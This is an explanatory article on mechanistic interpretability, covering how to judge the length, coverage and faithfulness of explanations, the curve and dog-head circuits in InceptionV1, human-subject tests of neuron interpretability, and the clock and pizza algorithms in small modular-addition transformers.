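# How interpretable are large neural networks? The evidence from circuits and the question of simple explanations

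## What counts as a simple explanation of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following, and those rules are hard to identify by inspecting the trained network. Researchers have nonetheless analysed parts of trained networks and found mechanisms that a person can follow. Some researchers expect most of what a large network does to have a fairly short explanation in human terms, while others think the readable mechanisms are exceptions and the rest is too intricate to summarise.

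### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and, in a simple design, outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −4 turns inputs of 3 and 1 into 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so it outputs 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −3, so it outputs 0. The weights, also called parameters, stay fixed after training, while the outputs, called activations, change with each input. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

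A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. In practice this is a running sum: a long list of numbers at each token position, to which every layer adds twice, once from its attention heads and once from a block of ordinary neurons (the MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step, the list after layer *n* is

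h*ₙ* = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn*ₙ* + MLP*ₙ*)

where h₀ encodes the token itself. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one component put into it. The MLP works on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions: a head scores the positions it can see and brings back a weighted mix of what they contain. In "the cat sat down because it", a head working at "it" might take most of its information from "cat".

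Some single neurons are easy to explain. A neuron that is active only on the word "blue" and pushes the output towards blue things can be described in one line. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and recipes, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. For example, adding a "refusal" direction to the residual stream makes a chat model more likely to turn down a request, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply. Barez and colleagues caution that finding such a direction doesn't show that it is the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal.

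Polysemantic neurons may result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero makes the result exact. When two features are active at strength 1, however, each reads only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only when few features are active together, and it makes a neuron take part in more than one feature. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

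A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, for instance by predicting C after A B C A B. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs does this. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, a head in the second layer, called the induction head, attends to the position with that information and raises the probability of C.

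Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means removing a component, or fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and seeing what changes. Suppose a model completes 90% of repeated sequences correctly, but only 30% after someone ablates the induction head. The necessity score in Barez and colleagues' survey is then 1 − 30/90, or about two thirds. Researchers can also ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step procedure in which researchers cut the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions with ablation and similar checks.

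### Four claims that go by one name

Much of the disagreement turns on what people mean by "simple". Under *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, one commenter wrote that whenever people look inside neural networks they find a great deal of fairly simple structure, and named the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on image classifiers. A second commenter asked what exactly this meant, and doubted that Olah's results should move anyone far in either direction. At least four claims can hide in a remark of that sort:

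- Some parts of the network are understandable.
- Most of the network's performance comes from things that are understandable.
- A short explanation of the network exists.
- People could find that explanation.

The discovery of an induction head supports the claim that some parts of a model have simple explanations. How much of the model's performance those parts produce has to be measured separately, and it can be low. In a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discussed replacing a language model's induction heads with a few lines of code that do only strict induction. They estimated that the code would recover 10 to 20% of the performance lost when those heads are ablated. This suggests that the heads do induction but also much else that nobody has described. Their best example of a well-explained component was a head in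 GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that suppresses the copying of tokens from earlier in the text. That explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40%.

An explanation that covers most of a network's performance isn't necessarily short. A record of every multiplication and addition a network performs on a given input is a complete explanation of what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), and grant that it has many of the virtues of a good one, since it is causal, consistent and open to refutation. But nobody wants it, because it is as long as the computation. An explanation therefore always exists, and the dispute is over whether there is a short one.

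A network may also have a short explanation that we cannot find. For example, a program of a few lines, started from a secret number, can print a billion digits that look random to anyone without the program. The program is a very short explanation of the digits, but studying the digits will not reveal it. Neural networks are probably easier to explain, since training shapes them to pick up regularities in the world. But whether people can understand those regularities is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no proof, and argue that mechanistic interpretability as a project is intractable if the conjecture is false.

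### Bits for performance

The second commenter under Hubinger's post also proposed making claims of simplicity exact by stating how many bits it takes, in terms people already know, to explain a given amount of a network's performance. In the commenter's example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters has a loss of 2 nats, and a human-readable manual of 300 kilobytes accounts for a loss of 2.5 nats.

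Loss is a language model's average prediction error, measured in nats per token; lower is better. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%, for the right token, and a loss of 2.5 nats corresponds to e⁻²·⁵, or about 8.2%. Someone who predicted text by following the manual would do noticeably worse than the model but far better than chance.

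The sizes differ far more. At 16 bits per weight, the model's 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which is some 670,000 times the size of the manual. The manual is 300 kilobytes, about as long as a short novel. Such a manual for a real language model would be strong evidence that most of what the model does is simple in the sense that matters here. The example is invented, and the commenter's own experience of interpretability research suggested the opposite, though the commenter added that a short explanation might exist that no one had found.

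The share of the model's performance that the manual explains depends on the baseline. The usual formula, which Barez and colleagues call loss recovery, measures how much of the gap between a baseline loss and the full model's loss the explanation closes. If the baseline is random guessing among 50,000 tokens, with a loss of about 10.8 nats, the manual closes (10.8 − 2.5)/(10.8 − 2), or 94%, of the gap. If the baseline is an older, weaker language model with a loss of 3 nats, the same manual closes (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2), or 50%.

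Grammar and common phrases account for most of the fall in loss from blind guessing, and even a weak model has learned them. One participant in the 2023 dialogue pointed out that GPT-2 Small's loss is most of the way from an ablated model's to GPT-4's, so an explanation could score very well and still leave out everything that makes GPT-4 the stronger model. The same participant estimated, subject to checking the numbers, that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave something like GPT-3.5. Another replied that the differences people care about come from a few crucial cases where the larger model is right and the smaller one wrong, and that an explanation might capture those even at a lower score. The score alone wouldn't show whether an explanation had captured them. One suggested remedy was to report the raw loss and see where it falls on the curve relating loss to training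 compute.

The phrase "in terms people already know" matters to the proposal because the length of an explanation depends on the reader as well as on the network. Suppose a model can complete a million obscure facts. At 20 bytes each, a list of them takes 20 megabytes, more than sixty times the length of the whole manual. But a reader who owns an encyclopaedia containing those facts needs only one line, saying that the model has learned that encyclopaedia. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) formalizes this by dividing an explanation's length into two parts. The first is the length needed to describe the components and how they fit together, which is the same for everybody. The second is the length needed to interpret each component, which varies with the interpreter. Dividing the network more finely makes each piece easier to describe but leaves more pieces to describe.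 The paper proves that the sum of the two lengths is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. A long explanation therefore doesn't prove that the network is complicated, since a shorter one may exist, though finding a short explanation does prove that the network is simple.

The commenter expected real manuals to be longer than the ideal because networks may express things that are unnatural in human terms. A concept that a network can hold in few weights could take a person many pages to explain.

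### Why length is not enough

A shorter description of a network isn't necessarily a better explanation of it. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the model above from 200 gigabytes to 50, often with little change in its outputs, but makes it no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that understanding and compression are closely related, since both exploit regularities, but they observe that a zip file isn't obviously more enlightening than the original file. They want explanations that compress a phenomenon in a way that helps a person grasp it. The commenter under Hubinger's post declined to equate simplicity with compressibility for the same reason.

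An explanation must also describe how the network computes its outputs. Two programs may both answer 102 when asked for 17 × 6, one by looking the product up in a table and the other by adding 17 six times. The explanation "it adds repeatedly" predicts the outputs of both programs but correctly describes only the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. An explanation with only behavioural faithfulness may fail on inputs that nobody tried.

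Judging the evidence therefore involves three quantities. Explanation length is the number of bits or pages needed to state the explanation in full. Coverage is the share of the network's performance or behaviour that the explanation accounts for. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network itself computes.

It is easy to make an explanation shorter, more faithful or broader in coverage at the expense of the other qualities. "It continues text the way a well-read person would" is short and covers a great deal, but describes no mechanism. The two-head induction circuit is short and, in a small model, faithful, but it covers only one behavior. The full record of the arithmetic is faithful and complete, but nobody could read it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes how an explanation approaches a copy of the model as it becomes more faithful, and so becomes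 harder to understand. The paper reports a proposal to judge explanations along the whole curve between faithfulness and complexity instead of at a single point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise sets faithfulness and coverage against legibility, and treats only faithfulness as non-negotiable. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns explanations into mathematical guarantees about accuracy, found that faithfulness also matters separately from length, since more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees even among proofs of the same length.

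Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, calls the supposed trade-off between completeness and description length premature and beside the point. He says he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk at all, by which he means something more basic than lacking a description of every part. This is a fair objection to starting research by measuring description length, since a new idea about how networks work could shorten every explanation at once. It is a weaker reason to leave figures for completeness and length out of a published result, because a reader who learns only that a circuit is elegant can't tell whether it explains most of a behaviour or a tenth of it.

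## Case studies in an image classifier: the circuits of Olah and colleagues

Chris Olah and his colleagues published a series of articles in 2020 and 2021, most of them about InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. The network has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough that a group of people could in principle go through them one at a time, and Olah's team at OpenAI set out to see what they would learn by doing so. Most of the field has since moved on to language models, but the articles persuaded many people that it was feasible to reverse engineer a neural network. Neel Nanda, in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, calls the image results one of the main things that convinced him it could be done at all.

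The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

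After thousands of hours of studying neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or some other direction in the layer's activations, is understandable. Even neurons that looked mysterious at first usually turned out to have a simple explanation.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

Their main example is a family of ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the ten cover roughly the full circle of orientations. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies that neuron with the same weights at every position.

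Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four of them concern what the neurons respond to:

- Feature visualisation. A program adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron is as active as possible, and the result is reliably a curve. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so this is evidence of cause and not only of correlation.
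- Photographs. The images in the training set that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation. Images that activate it moderately tend to have flatter curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
- Drawings. The neurons respond to artificial curves near the expected orientation, and do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- Rotation. As someone rotates a photograph, one neuron in the family gradually falls silent and the next becomes active.

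The other three concern the weights. The connections from earlier layers implement a sensible method for detecting curves. The later neurons that take input from the curve detectors detect circles, spirals and other things that contain curves. When the researchers set weights by hand, based on their understanding of the method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

None of these kinds of evidence would be enough alone. The photographs that most activate one of the neurons are often pictures of clocks, for example, so photographs alone can't rule out that it is a clock detector, but testing it on drawn curves can. Feature visualisation shows only what makes a neuron most active and may miss what it does the rest of the time.

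*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one neuron, numbered 379, across its range of activity. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how active the neuron had been on each, into four groups: curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. The groups matched the activations well. When the neuron was strongly active, the patch almost always contained the right sort of curve.

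Strong activations are very rare, however. Their frequency falls exponentially as activation strength increases, so when the neuron is active, it is usually barely active. Most of the patches that counted as curves fell in the range where the neuron was weakly active or silent. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves in photographs, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the standard chart of how many curves a detector misses and how many false alarms it gives.

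They proposed a different measure, which weights each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. An activation of 500 on one patch in a thousand then counts as much as an activation of 5 on one patch in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output.

That leaves 45% of the neuron's average output on patches where a careful person saw no suitable curve. The team thought most of these patches either had curves too faint for Cammarata to notice or set the neuron off through noise. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and no longer trusted his eyes. To check a patch, the team could work out which neurons in the layer below had contributed to the activation and draw what those neurons respond to. In many of the doubtful patches, the drawing revealed a subtle curve. The team's explanation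 seems plausible, but the article doesn't give the share of the 45% that comes from faint curves. So "it detects curves" explains somewhere between just over half and nearly all of this neuron's output.

The description also leaves out some of the neuron's behaviour on curves. Drawn curves can push its activation as high as 24 standard deviations above the average, and it tolerates large changes in radius, colour and brightness. Yet barely visible changes in a curve's angle or bend can move the activation by several standard deviations, which the phrase "curve detector" does not suggest. The team had planned to spend a week understanding the family but spent months. They thought that the main function of most neuron families can be seen at a glance, but that a complete investigation of these ten neurons would fill a book. The length of an explanation of the network therefore depends greatly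 on whether it covers only the neurons' main functions or all of their behaviour.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the neurons

The connections between the curve detectors and a set of cruder ones in the previous layer show most clearly how the curve detectors work. Each neuron takes input from a patch of the previous layer, so its connection to an earlier neuron is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in the patch. When the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around the arc are close to zero or slightly negative. The later neuron is therefore most active when a piece of curve runs in the right direction at each point along the arc. When the two neurons respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses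 the later neuron.

The same pattern recurs for every orientation, rotated to match. Olah and colleagues call such a circuit equivariant. They mention two simplifications. The grids they show come from multiplying two successive sets of weights, which ignores a step in between that sets negative values to zero. They also did not work out the role of a long tail of small connections to other neurons.

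In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the curve neurons back to the pixels. In outline, the first layers detect edges, edges combine into rough lines, rough lines combine into cleaner lines and small curves, and these combine into the curve detectors of layer 3b. Olah and Cammarata then rebuilt the circuit by hand, choosing every weight from their understanding of how it worked instead of copying or training it. They compared the artificial neurons with the original ones on drawn curves, and the two sets responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

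The circuit has around 50,000 weights, far too many for a person to explain one by one. But most are rotated copies of others, and on one estimate this symmetry cuts the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50. That leaves the equivalent of some 1,000 weights, organised by an idea that can be explained in a paragraph. This is the best evidence in the series for a short explanation, because the explanation was good enough to rebuild a neuron from. It also does better than most on faithfulness, because rebuilding a neuron shows only that a method would work, and here the original weights also show that the network uses something like that method.

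It is less clear how well the rebuilt neurons work. They did not handle colour and texture as the originals do. Nanda writes that the researchers could insert them into the network and "(mostly)" recover its original performance, but he gives no figure and warns that image models are outside his expertise. His list of open problems includes how much performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover and whether the claimed algorithm would pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The close match on drawn curves is good evidence for that kind of image only. To measure coverage in the sense of the previous section, we would need to know how much worse InceptionV1 gets at classifying photographs when the artificial neurons replace the natural ones.

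### Dog heads and cars

The dog-head circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers and ends in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. It is the team's main answer to a sceptic who accepts that networks detect simple things like curves in a readable way but doubts that the same is true of anything more abstract.

InceptionV1 detects a head facing either way by handling the two directions separately and then combining them, although it would be easier to respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of position. Over three layers, it has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the two sets inhibit each other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. Neurons that respond to a head joined to a neck do so only when the head is on the correct side. In the last step, a neuron takes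 positive input from both sets and so responds to a head facing in either direction. The regions from which it takes that input extend to different sides for the two directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. Olah and colleagues call the general pattern "unioning over cases", and were somewhat surprised that training could produce it.

The evidence here is thinner than for curves, consisting of the weights and pictures of what each neuron responds to. Eyes, fur and snouts also influence the final neurons through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, and Olah and colleagues don't say how much these connections contribute. Editing the weights would be a proper test of their account, and they proposed doing so but left it for a later article.

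The car example gives evidence both for and against interpretability. A neuron in layer 4c, in the middle of the network or a little after, detects cars. Its weights are very easy to read, with windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a dedicated car neuron. This is called superposition, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

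The car circuit can be understood, but it produces neurons that are hard to interpret, and InceptionV1 has many of these. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and feature visualisation shows that it responds to each separately rather than to a shared appearance. The method that worked well for curves fails on such neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter. Olah and colleagues describe this as a major challenge for their approach. They hoped that someone would find a way to unfold a network into neurons with one meaning each, or to train networks that have only such neurons.

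### How much of the network the circuits cover

The ten curve detectors are about 0.1% of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons. The network has between 5 and 7 million weights, depending on the version, so the 50,000 in the curve circuit are about 1% of them. The team learned more than these figures cover, because they also sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into families and described several other circuits. But sorting a neuron into a family explains much less about it than reading its weights and rebuilding it.

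Understanding a given share of the weights is also not the same as explaining that share of the network's performance. One early reader of *Zoom In* suggested measuring how much performance is explained by writing an independent program that does what the understood parts do, leaving out the rest, and seeing how much worse it performs. Neither *Zoom In* nor *Curve Detectors* reports such a test for the whole network.

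Only a small part of a network may matter for any one category. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that removes the connections that contribute least to each of the 1,000 output units of AlexNet, an older image classifier. The median unit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of its original score on a measure of how well the reduced network can stand in for the full one. This is mildly encouraging because it narrows down where to look, but nobody has yet explained what the remaining 5% do.

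The way the neurons were selected is a bigger problem than how few there are. The researchers chose curve detectors for good practical reasons. Curves are easy to draw, the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, and they resemble the edge detectors that everyone already accepted. These neurons are a sensible place to start, but the same reasons make them unrepresentative. Their symmetry is especially helpful, because one explanation covers ten neurons that detect curves at different rotations. It is doubtful that many later neurons come in such neat sets, although the left- and right-facing dog detectors show that some do. Nanda lists the search for more of them in late layers as an open problem.

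The team also found a feature that none of them had thought of in advance. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of the patch and smooth areas on the other. The team thinks they help the network find the edges of objects when the background is out of focus, and could test the feature with the same seven kinds of evidence. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that researchers see only the concepts they already have, although it doesn't show how many neurons the team tried and failed to interpret.

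Deciding what counts as an explanation also takes judgement. *Curve Detectors* describes a neuron in the layer after 3b that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs suggested that it really responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues present it as a case where interpretability can be subjective, since one could call the neuron either a curve detector or a detector of tilted circles.

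Olah and colleagues expected critics to say that work like this is too qualitative to be science. They replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Microscopes were neglected for some fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, and those drawings mattered although they measured very little. Olah and colleagues also argued that claims about circuits are easy to prove wrong, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit a weight. They conceded that claims this rigorous each cover very little of what the model does.

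This seems right as a defence of the claim that readable circuits exist, because a few well-examined cases are enough to show that. It helps much less with the claim that the typical neuron is understandable. That claim is about proportions, so supporting it requires sampling neurons at random and counting how many can be understood.

Another early objection to the claims in *Zoom In* was based on the success of residual networks, which can be far deeper than InceptionV1. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to a running total, much as the layers of a transformer do. One reader argued that a very deep network of this type looks more like a gradual adjustment of the data than a series of steps that a person could follow.

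The evidence for universality partly answers this objection. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which is a residual network. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. So residual networks contain at least some of the same readable features. But the examples are all from early vision, and Olah and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal. They also warn that two neurons in different models can be highly correlated yet detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. To establish universality properly, one would have to find the same features across several layers of several models and show that the same weights connect them. The team had not done this when they wrote, and the objection is about the weights between layers.

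### Tests with human subjects

Other researchers soon began to replace expert judgement with controlled experiments. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can learn anything about the units of InceptionV1 from the pictures Olah's team relied on. Participants saw a set of reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With feature visualisations as the reference images, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

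As a simple baseline, the researchers also included ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit. Participants did better with these, scoring 92%, and were faster and more confident. The gap remained when there was only one reference image (73% with photographs against 65% with feature visualisations), and it held for experts and lay people and for units picked by hand or at random. Feature visualisations are therefore informative, but less so than photographs.

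The scores on randomly chosen units are fairly encouraging about how understandable units are in general. But the task was easy. People had to tell photographs that activate a unit very strongly from photographs at the opposite extreme, and Cammarata's hand labels had also worked best at these extremes. A person could score well on neuron 379 by knowing that it responds to curves, without understanding the other 45% of its output. Someone could also do well on the neuron for cats and cars if the reference images included both.

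*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same sort of task to compare nine vision models, collecting more than 120,000 responses on 767 units. People did not understand the units of larger models, or of models trained on more data, any better. None of the newer models had more interpretable units than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and some of the most recent looked worse. This suggests that Olah's team had, presumably without knowing it, chosen a relatively favourable network. It also counts against the hope, reasonable in 2020, that better models would have cleaner concepts. The experiment tested only individual units, though, and a model could represent clean concepts as directions spread over many of them.

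### The curve detectors revisited

Later researchers returned to InceptionV1 with methods that look for such directions. *Curve Detectors* had reported two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations that the ten curve detectors respond to. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. The dictionary contained additional curve detectors, not visible in any single neuron, that fill gaps between the known ones. This gives some support to the original claim that features are directions and only sometimes neurons. It also means that the ten neurons were an incomplete account even of how this layer detects curves.

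*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single direction is often the wrong unit of analysis. The angle of a curve varies continuously, but a list of separate detectors, however long, divides that range into pieces. The paper's method groups directions into small blocks, so that one block can hold a whole continuous shape, or manifold, within the activations. Applied to InceptionV1, the method indicates that the curve detectors all read from one such manifold. Cammarata, who labelled the 800 patches, is among the paper's contributors.

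They first tested the method on artificial data, which they had made by adding together circles, spheres and other shapes, so they knew the right answer. Their three versions of the method recovered between 93 and 97% of the variance of each shape, close to the best achievable 99%, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder broke the shapes into fragments and recovered about 53%. On DINOv3, a modern vision model, blocks also gave a shorter description of the activations than single directions did, and a typical concept had two to four dimensions. The concepts included the lighting and shadows of a scene.

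Fel and colleagues' result is encouraging for anyone who hopes for short explanations, since one continuous feature replaces ten neurons and the extra detectors in the gaps between them. It is also a reason to be careful with the older counts, because the number of things to explain evidently depends on what one counts as a unit. But the method shortens only the description of the activations. Someone still has to read the weights to explain how the next layer turns a point on the curve manifold into a circle or a spiral.

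## Small networks taken apart completely

Olah's team explained a few circuits in a network with millions of weights. Other researchers have trained much smaller networks on a single mathematical task and tried to explain them completely. The best-known of these networks adds whole numbers modulo a fixed number, so the sums wrap round as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

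Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. The one they studied most closely has about 226,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. It reads two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It quickly learned those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get almost all the others right. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

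### Adding by turning round a circle

The network represents each number a as the point at angle wa on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that gives how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. This network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does with identities from school trigonometry:

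cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The first weights in the network look up the sines and cosines of a and b. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into the left-hand sides. For each candidate answer c, the last weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Wrapping round needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

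Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next. The point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97. The result, (−0.22, 0.97), is the point for 2. The scores of the seven candidates are as follows, with one frequency and then with more added in:

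| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but the scores for a wrong answer differ between frequencies and tend to cancel when added. Modulo 7, the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, so the network needs several.

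### How well the explanation held up

Nanda and colleagues first checked the network's outputs, which consist of about 1.4 million logits, one for each candidate answer to each addition problem. A sum of five cosines with fitted weights accounted for 95% of the logits' variance. Its loss was also lower than the network's, at 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

A simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt performance, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73).

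This is about the best evidence in the field. The explanation fits on a page, the researchers could test it on every possible input, and the network's internal activations largely match it. The explanation isn't exact, though. Seventy-nine neurons fit it less well, and the formulas describe what a neuron outputs without fully explaining how a neuron that can only add up its inputs and clip the result approximates a product.

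The explanation also let the researchers see the circuit forming during training, which accuracy alone had not revealed. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the circuit starts to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump. The jump comes when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removes the memorised answers.

### The clock and the pizza

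*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that many small transformers do not add in this way. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version with constant attention, which always weighted the two inputs equally. Both versions placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary one used the method above, which the paper calls the clock, but the constant-attention one used a method that nobody had described before.

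The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that come from the two inputs, and attention makes that possible. A network with constant attention can easily average the two points instead. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the dial, and every pair that does has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is nearest to. The region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called "pizza". Finding the slice requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

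The two methods give slightly different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. The network handles these pairs by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

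The extra factor also let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. When they kept one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input. The pizza method processes its two inputs the same way, and the similarity between the two responses was 99% in the constant-attention network, compared with 33% in the ordinary transformer.

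The explanation that scored 75% gets the mechanism wrong. Circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of variance, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. The two measures aren't identical, but a score in this range clearly doesn't rule out a rival mechanism.

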